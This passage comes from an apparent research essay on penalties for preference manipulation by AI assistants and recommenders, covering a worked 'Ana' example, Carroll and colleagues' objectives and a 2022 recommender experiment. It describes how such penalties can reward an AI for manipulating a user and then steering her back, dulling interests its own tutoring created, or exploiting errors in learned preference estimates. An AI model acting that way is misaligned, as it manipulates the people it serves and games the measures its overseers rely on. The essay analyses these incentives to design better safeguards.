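Once the manipulation has happened, Ana seems better off if the assistant brings her back. Her later choices will then follow from interests she had before anyone tried to profit from them, and the assistant will stop benefiting from the change. The change is also shorter. With the telescope on sale and a weight of 2, Ana spends one period at 7 instead of the five she would have spent there without a penalty.

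Naiff and Goel offer some support for this view in their discussion of physical side effects. They suggest that even undesirable offsetting may not be too bad if it happens soon. They also point out that an agent may have caused a large effect for reasons other than a calculated trade. It may, for instance, have acted before it had any concern for its impact. Suppose a company added a preference-shift penalty to an assistant that had spent a year exciting Ana about asteroids. If the assistant then brought her interest back down, it would repair an old harm, and the prospect of doing so could not have encouraged the original manipulation.

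But steering Ana back is also influence that she has not agreed to. The assistant may use the same methods as before, such as hiding astronomy articles or making the subject look dull. She may also have come to value her new interest. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) criticizes existing remedies for ignoring people's preferences about their own preferences. Some users like how content changes them, and the paper argues that only knowledge of these meta-preferences can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones. If Ana is glad to have become interested in astronomy, even though the assistant's reasons were bad, reversing the change takes away something she wants to keep.

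Asking the person is unlikely to settle the matter, because the answer depends on when one asks. Bob would originally want the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he came to believe them. Once he believed them, he would want the system always to show them, even if he later stopped believing. Carroll and colleagues note that changing the story while keeping the mathematics the same can make the influence look desirable, so the mathematics alone may not determine which of Bob's preferences the system should follow.

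Judging events by a person's final preferences can even favour leaving the manipulation in place. One constraint that Kanwal and Tran propose limits how dissatisfied a person may be, by that standard, with the whole course of events. Ana may be pleased with her telescope if she stays at 7, but she is more likely to regret buying it once the assistant has restored her to 4. By this test the restored Ana has fared worse, although the only difference is that she now judges the purchase by her earlier standards. Her regret is arguably useful, since it might lead her to return the telescope or stop using the assistant. A restoration that also made her forget why she had bought it would remove that protection.

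The arguments for restoring are strongest soon after a manipulation that the person would reject both before and afterwards. They weaken as time passes and as the person or others come to rely on the change. A natural-shift baseline doesn't account for these differences. It gives an agent an incentive to reverse the agent's own effects as far as possible without considering what harm the reversal might do, as Naiff and Goel observe of the baseline's physical counterpart.

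Even where restoring a person's preferences is better, doing so should not necessarily cancel the penalty for manipulating them. A court may order a thief to return stolen money without treating the theft as if it had never happened. A penalty on the final state does treat the manipulation that way, so an assistant that restores the preferences in time avoids the penalty entirely. A penalty applied in every period still counts the periods before the restoration, although it may be too small to outweigh the value of a telescope.

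### The evidence so far

There appears to be no published experiment in which a trained agent manipulated a real or simulated person and then steered them back in response to a penalty, although the incentive to do so follows from the objectives.

The closest results concern physical side effects. The gridworld agents learned to collect a reward for rescuing a vase and then put it back on the belt to cancel the resulting deviation. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) tested agents in a simulated world of patterns, some static and some changing at random, and found that a penalty on impact made the agents less safe around the changing patterns. The penalty gave them an incentive to destroy newly formed patterns, because doing so brought the world closer to its initial configuration. Those patterns had formed by themselves, so the agents were not covering up a change of their own. Both results make it more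 plausible that a trained agent would respond to an incentive to steer a person back, but they don't show how people would respond to being manipulated and then steered back.

In the most relevant experiment with simulated people, Carroll and colleagues trained recommenders with a penalty on preference shifts. They describe no reversal, but there was little reason to expect any, because they summed the deviation over every timestep and the recommender earned its reward from engagement throughout the interaction, not from a one-off gain such as a sale. A test of the incentive would need simulated users whose tastes can return to where they were, and either a penalty applied late in the interaction or a one-off gain. The example of Ana suggests that a test with a one-off gain and a penalty in every period would show lasting manipulation at low penalty weights, brief manipulation followed by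 restoration at intermediate weights, and no manipulation at high weights.

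## Cancelling the changes that help brings about

An assistant that has nothing to gain from Ana's interest in astronomy can still have a reason to reduce it. Suppose Ana asks for help understanding the night sky. The company gives the assistant a single reward of 10 for tutoring her in the first period and no reward for clicks. As she learns, her interest rises from 4 to 7 and stays at 7 for all five periods unless the assistant lowers it. The natural-shift baseline is still 4, and the penalty applies in every period.

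| What the assistant does | Total | At λ = 0.5 | At λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't help | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Helps and leaves her interested | 10 − 15λ | 2.5 | −5 |
| Helps, then discourages her in the second period | 10 − 3λ | 8.5 | 7 |

The assistant might discourage her by answering her later questions tediously, or by steering her toward another hobby. At a weight of 0.5, this earns it 6 points more than leaving her interested. At any weight between 2/3 and 10/3, such as 1, leaving her interested earns less than refusing to help, so the assistant gains from helping only if it then undoes the effect. Even below that range, it earns the most by discouraging her, because it already has the reward for tutoring and her interest brings it only penalties.

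If the company also rewarded the assistant for clicks, as in the earlier example, Ana's interest of 7 would bring in 3 extra points per period, which exceeds the penalty at any weight below 1. At a weight of 0.5, that assistant would therefore leave her new interest alone, while the tutor with no commercial stake in it would destroy it.

These figures are arithmetic on an invented case, not the behavior of a trained system.

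### Which changes an assistant should undo

For physical side effects, Krakovna and colleagues hold that an agent should undo an effect unless it is part of the task's objective. Some effects on a person's mind fit this criterion easily. Suppose the assistant helps Ana choose a telescope and happens to mention a $2,000 model first. She had meant to spend $300, but $900 now seems cheap. Psychologists call this anchoring, where the first number a person hears pulls later judgments toward it. Ana's new willingness to spend was not part of the help she wanted, so the assistant should correct it, much as the agent that goes to the store should close the door behind it. Dulling the interest that the tutoring awakened is more like putting the vase back on the belt, which undoes what the task was meant to achieve.

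Accidental effects of this kind are hard to avoid. Kanwal and Tran cite experiments in which people favored a medical treatment when told its survival rate but not when told the equivalent mortality rate. An assistant explaining the treatment has to use some wording, and any wording may shift the patient's preference. Giving both rates would be a welcome form of offsetting.

A penalty on distance applies to both the anchored price and the awakened interest, and it does not depend on how the assistant brings the person back. To return Ana to $300, the assistant could tell her what most beginners pay, or it could mention a $50 toy telescope so that the low number pulls her estimate back down. Either might work, but the toy telescope would do so by distorting her judgment a second time.

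Many changes fall between these two cases. After a month of lessons, Ana may have stopped reading her horoscope, begun to stay up late and dropped out of her running club. These changes all followed from the teaching, but the assistant didn't need any of them in order to teach her. The distinction that Lindner and colleagues draw between instrumental states and consequences of the task would therefore seem to protect them all from being cancelled. Yet an assistant could reasonably point out that she is sleeping less, while reviving her faith in horoscopes would be intrusive.

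### Marking the intended changes in the reward

The equivalent of Krakovna and colleagues' remedy for the vase, a reward for every period in which it is whole, is a bonus $q$ for every period in which Ana's interest is at 7. The assistant then leaves her interest alone if the bonus exceeds the penalty, that is, if

$$q > 3\lambda.$$

But the assistant can also collect this bonus without teaching her anything, by exciting her with stories about killer asteroids and keeping her excited. This earns $5(q - 3\lambda)$, which is positive under the same condition. Any bonus large enough to protect an interest that came from tutoring is therefore also large enough to make manipulation worthwhile for the assistant. This hardly matters with the vase, because the designer wants it whole however the agent manages it, but when the rewarded state is a person's preference, pursuing it may itself be harmful.

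The designer could give the bonus only after a lesson, but if the lesson left Ana unmoved, the assistant would still gain by adding the asteroid stories. Basing the bonus on what she has learned, perhaps measured by a quiz, avoids that problem but does not protect her interest.

A better reward would credit the interest only if it arose in the right way. Designers would then have to specify which changes in a person are part of the help, and often they can't. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) separates changes in which people learn about their own desires from genuine changes of value through drift, volition or transformation. Learning makes the later preferences better informed than the earlier ones, which is a reason to follow them, but after a genuine change of value they are in no sense more informed or more rational. Ana's clicks would look the same whether she had discovered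 that astronomy was the sort of thing she had always liked or the lessons had made her into someone who likes it.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) raises a similar difficulty, based on evidence that people's moral preferences vary over time. Some of the variation may reflect real moral reasoning, which an AI system should take into account, and some may be random. Technical methods exist for both cases, such as reweighting the data for legitimate change and noise-robust optimization for random change, but choosing between them requires knowing why the person's preferences changed.

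Sharma and colleagues had to draw such a line when they classified conversations with Claude. Their instructions separate distorted values from legitimate development largely by what the user says afterwards, such as that they felt talked into a moral position or resented having deferred to the AI. Without explicit evidence that the AI caused the shift or the regret, the classifier should answer "no" or "unknown". This rule is sensible for counting harms after the event, but a reward has to be computed while the assistant is still acting. Regret is also a poor guide to the loss of an interest, because Ana may not miss astronomy once the assistant has discouraged her.

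A more basic measurement problem is that satisfying a want usually changes it. Carroll and colleagues mention a person who no longer wants an AI assistant to serve breakfast because they have just eaten it. They doubt that this should count as a change of preference, but they point out that current methods of learning what people want don't separate satiation from preference. A penalty built on such a method would compare the person who has eaten with the hungry person they would have been without the assistant. The assistant could then lower its penalty by making the person want breakfast again.

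Beliefs raise the same difficulty. If the preference state includes everything that affects how Ana evaluates things, it includes much of what the tutor taught her, and confusing her about the planets would bring her closer to the baseline.

### When reward functions change

The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues gives a general framework for these problems. The standard model of sequential decisions, a Markov decision process, has a set of states, a set of actions, probabilities for moving between states, and one reward function. Their *dynamic reward* version adds a set $\Theta$ of preference states, each with its own reward function $R_\theta(s, a, s')$. An action can now change the person as well as the world, according to the probabilities

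$$\mathcal{T}(s_{t+1}, \theta_{t+1} \mid s_t, \theta_t, a_t).$$

Any of the reward functions can score any step, including steps taken while the person has different preferences. In the conspiracy example, Bob's original reward function can score what the system shows him after his conversion, and his later reward function can score what it showed him before. Carroll and colleagues call a case normatively ambiguous if no policy is best under every reward function the person could come to have. Bob's case is ambiguous because the best policy under one of his reward functions is the opposite of the best policy under the other.

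Carroll and colleagues use a second story to argue against settling such cases with a general rule about which reward function counts. Diana is tired and scrolling through her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can leave her there or nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want the nudge. Once she has exercised, she is energized and wants the trainer to nudge her in future, even when she is tired and objects. The numbers are the same as in Bob's case, and each action changes the person in the same way. But many people who want the system to respect Bob's original preferences would side with the energized Diana. If they are right about both, any rule that looks only at the mathematical structure gets one of the two cases wrong.

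One reply is that designers should add to the model whatever makes Bob's conversion objectionable and Diana's welcome. Carroll and colleagues accept that the descriptions are incomplete, but they doubt that anyone could collect all the relevant information in practice, least of all as numerical rewards.

### Scoring everything by the initial preferences

A designer who can't say which changes are good might try to ignore changes altogether. Under the *initial-reward objective*, the system maximizes

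$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} R_{\theta_0}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\theta_0$ is the preference state at the start and $H$ is the number of periods. This differs from a penalty with an initial-preference baseline, because the objective contains no charge for distance. The person may change freely, but the system goes on scoring its actions as the person would have scored them at the start.

A system that scores its actions by a person's initial reward function can still drive that person back to preferences they have given up. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system begins. His initial reward function favors conspiracy theories, so the system shows him some in every period. If he stops believing them on his own, which Carroll and colleagues model as a small random chance, the system still uses his initial reward function. It therefore shows him more conspiracy theories, and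 he believes them again. Strictly, this isn't offsetting, since the system did not cause the change it cancels. It converts him back as a by-product of serving preferences he no longer has.

If the system's own help caused the change, the same objective can lead it to undo that help. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot for a man named Charlie, who at first endorses his own unhealthy patterns of thought. A chatbot trained on his initial evaluations would encourage those patterns, even if he would otherwise have come to question them. If one session weakened them, the chatbot would have an incentive to strengthen them again in the next. Retraining it periodically might not solve the problem, because by then Charlie may just repeat his earlier preferences.

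The system may also stop a change before it begins. In another of their examples, a robot and a person play Overcooked, a game about making soup together. The person enjoys delivering finished dishes and has no interest in handling onions, but would come to enjoy it after putting some in a pot. This new taste would lower the value of later play, as measured by the initial reward function. The robot therefore gains by blocking the person from adding an onion, even when adding one would raise the joint score. This conclusion comes from analyzing the game's incentives, not from observing a trained robot.

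The initial-reward objective doesn't reliably keep people as they were, either. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Their character, Derek, wants to be a poet but does nothing about it. His AI assistant could motivate him to start, but he would hate being a poet. The policy that scores best by his initial ambition is to get him to write poetry and keep him at it, although he would then rate every period at −10.

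To avoid locking people in, Carroll and colleagues consider a *natural-shift objective*, which scores each period by the preferences the person would probably have had at that time without the system:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1} \sum_{\theta} P(\theta_t = \theta \mid \pi_{\text{noop}})\, R_\theta(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}).$$

Here $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the inaction policy. This objective helps the Bob who starts as a believer. In the model he returns to his natural outlook when the system does nothing, so after the first period the objective no longer favors conspiracy theories. It doesn't help Derek, who without the assistant would have kept his ambition and never acted on it, so the assistant still pushes him into poetry. Ana's new interest would not count under this objective. The assistant would keep choosing articles for someone whose interest is at 4, which might let her interest fade, but the objective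 would not reward the fading itself.

### Matching the whole natural path

Carroll and colleagues also consider a stricter objective, which forbids influence outright. The system maximizes the reward that the person gives at each moment, but only among policies that satisfy

$$P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi) = P(\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{H-1} \mid \pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

The left side is the probability of each path of preferences under the system's policy, and the right side is that path's probability under inaction. This *constrained objective* rules out manipulating Ana and then steering her back, since even one period at 7 breaks the constraint and a later return to 4 doesn't repair it. For the same reason, the assistant can't awaken her interest by tutoring her and then discourage it.

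The assistant can, however, cancel the change as it happens. Suppose it explains the night sky correctly but makes every lesson dull, or adds remarks about cold nights and expensive equipment. Ana learns what she asked about, but her interest stays at 4. The constraint permits this, and the assistant earns the full 10. A penalty in every period does not prevent it either, because the same behavior earns 10 at any weight, more than any row of the table above. The assistant now prevents Ana from developing an interest instead of removing one she had.

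The constraint also leaves a gap when outcomes are random, because it compares probabilities rather than individual histories. For example, without the assistant, Ana might have had an even chance of taking up astronomy, depending on whether a friend lent her a telescope. The assistant must preserve the even chance, but not its dependence on the friend. If a shop has telescopes in stock half the time, the assistant could satisfy the constraint by awakening her interest when they are in stock and suppressing it when they aren't.

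Krakovna and colleagues discuss a related problem with physical side effects. For example, a person who walks into a room might knock over a vase one time in ten. The researchers want to compare the agent's effects with what would have happened on that particular occasion, not with an average over all occasions. A designer can do this in a simulation by reusing the same random numbers, but the researchers don't know how to do it outside a simulation.

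The constraint is also very restrictive. Carroll and colleagues worked out the best policies for five small examples, including those of Bob, Derek and Diana. Under the constrained objective, the system took the default action in all five, partly because they built the examples so that every other action changes the person's preferences. A real assistant can do many things, such as booking a train, that hardly affect what anyone wants. But a tutor's or therapist's main purpose may be to change the person. If Charlie's thinking would have grown more unhealthy without the chatbot, the constraint requires the chatbot to leave that decline just as likely.

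### Influence that every reward function accepts

Carroll and colleagues propose an alternative that allows influence without asking designers to define which influence is legitimate. They call a policy *unambiguously desirable* if every reward function the person could come to have rates it at least as highly as inaction:

$$EU_\theta(\pi) \geq EU_\theta(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for all } \theta \in \Theta.$$

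$EU_\theta(\pi)$ is the expected total reward when $R_\theta$ scores every step. Inaction always passes this test, so they add a tie-breaker. The system must not choose a policy if another permitted policy is at least as good under every reward function and better under at least one. They call the combined objective ParetoUD.

In their example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and the AI system can persuade Taylor to take up either career or do nothing. Taylor would come to prefer whichever career Taylor took up, but would consider staying undecided the worst outcome both before and after the change. The system may therefore encourage either career, whereas a rule against all influence would leave Taylor undecided.

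The rule extends an idea from the debate over nudges, the small changes governments make to how a choice is presented in order to steer people. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if it makes people better off as judged by themselves. As Pettigrew (2022) explains in *Nudging for changing selves*, this test can fail when the nudge changes a person's values, since the person may approve afterwards only because of the change. Carroll and colleagues describe Pettigrew's remedy as requiring approval both before and after the nudge. Thaler and Sunstein's weaker test would fail in Ana's case too. If the assistant tutored her and then discouraged her until she lost interest, she might well approve of having her evenings free.

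Unambiguous desirability takes the interested Ana's preferences into account, but it doesn't always protect her interest. Suppose Ana scores receiving no help at 0, both at 4 and at 7. At 4, she wants to understand the sky but not to spend her nights under it, so she gives 6 to lessons that leave her interested and 8 to lessons followed by discouragement. At 7, she gives 10 to the first policy and 3 to the second. Both policies score higher than no help at 4 and at 7, but Ana prefers the second at 4 and the first at 7. ParetoUD therefore allows the assistant to undo its help. It would forbid this only if Ana at 4 liked the first policy at least as much as the second.

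The framework also has no direct way to express a wish to keep an interest. Its reward functions score actions and states of the world, but not changes from one reward function to another. Carroll and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest that scoring these changes might better capture personal autonomy.

Requiring agreement makes the system cautious. Bob's two reward functions conflict so completely that only inaction is allowed, which seems right. Diana's conflict in the same way, so the trainer has to leave her on the couch. But the rule also permits some influence that looks doubtful. In one of the five examples, a man drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and always falls one short of his target. ParetoUD lets the system make him anxious enough about dehydration that he aims for three and so drinks two. Carroll and colleagues were unsure whether this was acceptable.

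Kanwal and Tran object that the rule would probably recommend inaction much of the time in real situations. They also argue that robustness to every possible preference becomes trivial unless designers say how to evaluate preference change. Carroll and colleagues concede much of this and suggest that designers should perhaps reconsider whether to build a system that has no unambiguously good action available.

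The system also becomes more cautious as its power to persuade grows. A reward function counts if any policy could bring it about, including a manipulative policy that the system would never adopt. If the assistant could turn Ana into an astrology devotee who resented every astronomy lesson, that possible Ana's objection would be enough to block the tutoring that the actual Ana asked for. A less persuasive assistant that couldn't change her in this way would be free to teach her.

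## A recommender trained with a preference-shift penalty

The most direct evidence on how a system behaves under a preference-shift penalty comes from a 2022 experiment by Carroll and colleagues. They trained recommenders on simulated users, some with a penalty and some without. The penalty prevented the most extreme shifts in the users' preferences. It also created an incentive to steer users back toward the baseline after they had moved away from it, but we can't tell from the published results whether any recommender did this.

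### The simulated users

Nobody can observe a real person's preferences directly, so Carroll and colleagues simulated users whose preferences they knew. Each user's preference state and each item of content is a direction on a circle, measured in degrees. Engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two. An item scores 1 if it matches the user's taste exactly, 0 if it is at a right angle to it, and −1 if it points the opposite way. In slides for a talk about the paper, they use "sensationalized news" and "dry journalism" as examples of contrasting tastes.

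At each step the recommender shows a feed, which is a mix of content from around the circle, and the user has to pick one item. Let $\theta_t$ be the user's preference vector. The probability of picking item $x$ is then proportional to

$$(\text{share of } x \text{ in the feed}) \times e^{\beta\, x \cdot \theta_t},$$

where $\beta$ sets how reliably the user picks what suits them. It varies with the user's taste, with a peak of 1 at 80° and a higher peak of 4 at 270°. If the feed is an even mix, average engagement works out at about 0.45 per pick for a user at 80° and 0.86 for a user at 270°. A recommender that maximizes engagement therefore gains by moving users to 270°. The researchers built in this incentive deliberately and acknowledge that real settings may lack it.

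Users start with tastes clustered around 130°. Their tastes then change according to a model adapted from economics, in which people partly choose their own preferences. Users expect future feeds to resemble the most common content in the current one, and they lean toward tastes that such feeds would satisfy. A recommender can therefore shift users' tastes by filling the feed with one kind of content.

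The natural-shift baseline comes from a random recommender, which in this experiment always shows the even mix. With that recommender, users' preferences drift toward 80° but stay fairly spread out. A recommender trained only for long-term engagement drives them toward 270° and concentrates them there.

### The penalized objective

Let $x_t$ be the item the user picks and $b_t$ the baseline. Carroll and colleagues define the distance between the actual and the baseline preferences as

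$$D = \sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[x_t \cdot \theta_t - x_t \cdot b_t\right].$$

The first term is the user's engagement with the item, and the second is the engagement the same item would have brought under the baseline preferences. The objective subtracts two such distances from total engagement, one from the initial preferences $\theta_0$ and one from the natural preferences $\theta^{\text{nat}}_t$. With penalty weights $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$, it becomes

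$$\sum_t \mathbb{E}\left[(1-\lambda_1-\lambda_2)\, x_t \cdot \theta_t + \lambda_1\, x_t \cdot \theta_0 + \lambda_2\, x_t \cdot \theta^{\text{nat}}_t\right].$$

Each pick thus earns a weighted sum of three scores: one by the user's current preferences, one by their initial preferences and one by their natural preferences. The researchers gave the three scores equal weight, which amounts to setting both penalty weights to 1/3. If both weights were 1/2, the score by current preferences would drop out, and at higher weights the recommender would gain when users liked their picks less. (One algorithm listing in the paper adds the distance instead of subtracting it, but the results fit subtraction.)

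The researchers describe this mixture as a way to hedge against uncertainty about how to value preference change. In their 2024 paper, Carroll and colleagues classify the earlier work under the natural-shift objective, which can still reward influence, as it did in Derek's case.

### Results with full knowledge of the users

In the first test, the recommenders trained directly on the simulated users, and the researchers computed every score with full knowledge of how preferences change. They compared long-horizon reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error to maximize reward over the whole interaction, with myopic training, which counts only the reward at the current step. The table shows total scores averaged over 1,000 interactions.

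| Recommender | By current preferences (engagement) | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, with penalty | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

Without a penalty, the long-horizon recommender got the most engagement, but its picks scored about zero when judged by users' initial preferences and below zero when judged by their natural preferences. With the penalty, both scores rose sharply and engagement fell by about 30%. Carroll and colleagues call this loss slight, which seems to understate it, although engagement was only about 8% below that of the unpenalized myopic recommender.

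The penalty increased the myopic recommender's engagement. In this simulation, preferences change only after a user makes a pick, so a myopic recommender has no reason to move users toward 270° or to steer them back. Any effect it has on their preferences is a by-product of optimizing for the current step, and the researchers call the resulting behavior somewhat arbitrary.

Some recommenders that look myopic effectively optimize over a long horizon. Suppose a company always shows the video it predicts will lead to the longest viewing session, and repeatedly retrains its predictions on the results. Carroll and colleagues show that, under idealized conditions, this process converges to the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning. Such a recommender could therefore acquire the same incentives, including any incentive to steer users back.

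### Results with estimated preferences

A real company would know only which feeds it had shown and what users had picked. Carroll and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on 7,500 simulated histories of ten steps each. The network takes a user's history and predicts a probability distribution over the user's next preferences. The researchers used the choice formula above to turn that distribution into a predicted pick, and trained the network to give the actual picks high probability. Although the training data included no preferences, the network estimated them almost as well as an exact calculation with full knowledge of how they change, even when the researchers supplied a somewhat inaccurate choice formula.

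Estimating the natural-shift baseline requires two more networks. One infers a user's initial preferences from their later choices, and the other predicts how those preferences would have changed under the random recommender. The second network's predictions were somewhat less accurate than the others.

The researchers then used the learned model both to train long-horizon recommenders and to score them. Because they had simulated the users, they could compare the estimated scores with the true ones.

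| Long-horizon recommender | Natural score, true | Natural score, estimated | Sum, true | Sum, estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty, trained on the users | −1.09 | 2.05 | 6.33 | 8.91 |
| With penalty, trained on the users | 4.57 | 3.88 | 16.05 | 14.87 |
| No penalty, trained in the model | −1.83 | 1.48 | 3.36 | 7.17 |
| With penalty, trained in the model | 4.43 | 4.41 | 15.52 | 15.15 |

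The penalty worked nearly as well when the recommender was trained in the model instead of on the users. The model's estimates ranked both penalized recommenders far above both unpenalized ones, though they reversed the order of the two penalized ones. But the estimates were much too favorable for the recommenders that shifted preferences most. For the unpenalized recommender trained on the users, the true distance from the natural preferences was 8.58, while the model's estimate was 3.53. This is probably because the training histories came from recommenders that behaved more or less randomly, so they contained few users whom a recommender had pushed steadily in one direction.

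This penalty depends on estimated preferences, including an estimate of the user's initial preferences that the system revises after every pick during training. A recommender might lower its penalty without restoring the user's earlier preferences, by eliciting picks that make those preferences appear closer to the current ones. This couldn't work on average if the estimates came from exact probability calculations, but a learned network makes errors that a recommender could exploit. The paper reports no such behavior.

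### Incentives to bring users back

The objective gives the recommender an incentive to cancel changes in preferences, including changes its own help brought about. Suppose that Ana's initial and natural preferences are both at 130° and that she always picks items that match her current taste exactly. With equal weights, the sum of the three scores for a pick when her taste is at an angle $a$ from the baseline is

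$$1 + 2\cos a.$$

This is 3 at the baseline and 2 when Ana is 60° away. If the recommender has moved her 60°, it gains 1 point at every step after it has brought her back, whether it moved her by helping her discover astronomy or by manipulating her.

The recommender can also leave her taste alone and show her more of what she used to like. If she picks an item that matches her old taste when her current taste is 60° away, the pick scores 0.5 by her current preferences and 1 by each of the other two, for a total of 2.5. In this simulation, though, such a feed would draw her taste back toward the baseline, because users adapt to what they expect to see.

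The recommender won't cancel every change. It does better to leave Ana where she is if her picks have become reliable enough to make up for the lower scores by her earlier preferences. If average engagement, with feeds centered on her taste, is $\rho$ at her new taste and $\rho_b$ at the baseline, this requires

$$\rho\,(1 + 2\cos a) > 3\rho_b.$$

A 30° shift in preferences must raise engagement by about 10% to outweigh the penalty, and a 60° shift must raise it by 50%. Beyond 120°, no increase is enough. So the objective can reward a small, permanent manipulation that makes Ana more predictable, but also reward undoing a larger change that she values.

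This objective gives the recommender less reason to manipulate Ana temporarily and then restore her preferences. The penalty applies at every step, and these simulated users offer no one-off gain like the telescope sale because engagement from a single pick is at most 1. Restoring a user's preferences also takes several steps and brings a benefit only afterward, so the recommender has little reason to start near the end of an interaction.

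The starting point of the natural path matters for people who have used a recommender for years. Carroll and colleagues point out that previous recommenders may already have pushed such users to extremes, which a prediction starting from the present would miss. They therefore start the natural path at the user's first interaction, so earlier shifts never become part of the baseline. If Ana took up astronomy two years ago with the recommender's help, her interest still counts as a deviation today.

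### What the signed distance permits

Unlike an ordinary distance, $D$ can be zero or negative when preferences have changed. Suppose Ana's taste has moved from 130° to 190° and she picks an item at 160°. The item is 30° from both her old and new tastes and scores 0.87 under each, so $D$ is zero despite the 60° shift. If she picks an item at 140°, which suits her old taste better than her new one, $D$ is −0.34 and the recommender gets a bonus instead of a penalty.

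In the experiment, picks under the penalized long-horizon recommender scored 5.28 by current preferences and 6.21 by initial ones, so the distance from the initial preferences was negative, at −0.93. A total near zero doesn't show that users' preferences stayed the same, because steps with a negative distance can cancel steps with a positive one. The penalty measures how well the picks suit the baseline preferences, and this only indirectly measures how far a person's preferences have changed.

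Carroll and colleagues warn about the incentive to keep a user's initial preferences static. Adding the natural-shift baseline weakens this incentive but does not remove it. Suppose Ana's taste would naturally move from 130° to 80°, and she again picks items that match her taste. The recommender scores 2.64 points per step when her taste is at either 130° or 80°, but 2.81 when it is at 105°, halfway between them. It therefore does best by preventing half of the change that would have happened without it.

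Consistent with this, the recommender in the experiment scored higher by users' initial preferences than by their natural preferences. The result isn't proof, because natural preferences were more spread out, which lowers the average score of any one kind of content.

That averaging also affects people whose preferences might naturally have shifted in different directions. If Ana's preferences would naturally have ended up at 80° or 180° with equal probability, an item at 130° scores 0.64 on average under those preferences, while an item at 80° scores 0.41. The objective then favors keeping her preferences at 130°, where they would never have ended up naturally.

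### What would reveal a reversal

The published totals add up all the steps of an interaction, so readers can't recover the order of events from them. If the weights are equal and the picks match the user's taste, spending half the interaction 60° from the baseline and half at the baseline gives the same total as staying about 41° away throughout.

The plots show the distribution of preferences across a whole group of users at each step, so a detour that everyone took at the same time would be visible. But if a recommender moved a different tenth of the users to 170° at each step and brought the previous tenth back, the plots would look the same as if one tenth had moved to 170° and stayed there.

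A test would have to follow individual users. Researchers could run each simulated user twice with the same random numbers, once with the penalized recommender and once with the random one, and record the angle between the two preference states at every step. A large peak followed by a small final angle would suggest a reversal. To check whether the user had simply drifted back, researchers could copy the user at the peak and run the copy with the random recommender. If the original returned faster than the copy, the penalized recommender was steering the user back.

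The test should also cover several penalty weights. Based on the true scores in the first table, the penalized long-horizon policy already beats the unpenalized one when both weights exceed about 0.14. Carroll and colleagues report results only for no penalty and for weights of 1/3, so they could have missed a policy that is best at weights in between. Training took them less than 30 minutes per condition on a laptop, so testing more weights would take little compute.

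Measuring people only before and after an interaction would miss a shift that was fully reversed in between. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines belief shift as the rating after a conversation minus the rating before it, on a scale of 0 to 100. In its experiment, human participants moved an average of 15.3 points toward a manipulative agent's goal, or 3.3 points when an interface disclosed the manipulation as it happened. The measure suits that experiment, but it would record zero for a participant whom an agent moved by 30 points and then moved back.

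The post *On preference manipulation in reward learning processes* suggests having a person judge the preference shift that a learned model predicts, so that the judge sees the outcome without consuming the content that caused it. This proposal has the same limitation, because the judge would need to see the whole predicted path to notice a reversal.

### Experiments since 2022

No one seems to have published a rerun of the 2022 penalty in 2025 or 2026. Farquhar and colleagues also trained recommenders, but with an objective that does not reward changing preferences. Later work has mostly studied influence without penalizing it or has penalized something else. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) analyze a recommender that learns users' tastes while wrongly assuming those tastes are fixed. They find that it can polarize users' preferences when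 it relies heavily on what it has already learned, but they don't train it to avoid this.

*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest training experiment. Its recommender has one part that maximizes engagement and another that discourages excessively long sessions. In simulations of users with varying impulsivity and preferences, this reduced addiction-like behavior without sacrificing engagement. However, the method limits how much people use a service, which does not give the recommender an incentive to restore their tastes.

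Newer methods could make recommenders more effective at steering users, whether toward new preferences or back toward earlier ones. *Trajectory-Based Recommender Systems as Control Systems* (2026) proposes a recommender that plans a sequence of items to guide a user toward a target state, offers the best candidates and plans again after each choice. If a designer chose the user's earlier preferences as the target, the same method would steer the user back toward them.

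Researchers have also continued to train recommenders inside learned models of users. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) reports that its recommender earned the highest total reward over ten rounds, but the score came from the same learned simulator that had guided its training. The paper describes the simulator as a useful proxy for reward and "not an oracle for deterministic human behavior". That limitation matters because, in the 2022 results, the learned model's scores were most misleading for the recommenders that shifted preferences most.

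Real users can also refuse what a recommender offers, whereas users in the 2022 simulation always had to pick something. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who try to limit how far their opinions drift by choosing whether to consume recommended content. Such people could resist both manipulation and a recommender's attempt to restore their earlier preferences.

Companies keep retraining their recommenders, which could also interfere with a preference-shift penalty. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a platform's campaign to weaken engagement loops. The recommender learned from the data the campaign generated and afterward reinforced the loops the campaign was meant to weaken. Under a preference-shift penalty, the next model would similarly estimate what users want partly from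 choices they made while the previous recommender was steering them back.

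## Which baselines avoid offsetting and what they permit instead

The penalty on the 2022 recommenders rewarded reversing changes in users' preferences because it compared those preferences with a baseline that stayed fixed whatever the recommender did. Krakovna and colleagues found the same incentive in gridworld agents and concluded that a penalty meant to cover reversible changes has to use the stepwise baseline. Preference changes are often reversible, so this advice seems to apply to them too. In Ana's case, the stepwise baseline protects her interest in astronomy but puts only a small penalty on lasting manipulation. The advice comes from experiments with trained agents that moved vases and sushi dishes, while the results for Ana below come from arithmetic.

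### Baselines that stay where they are

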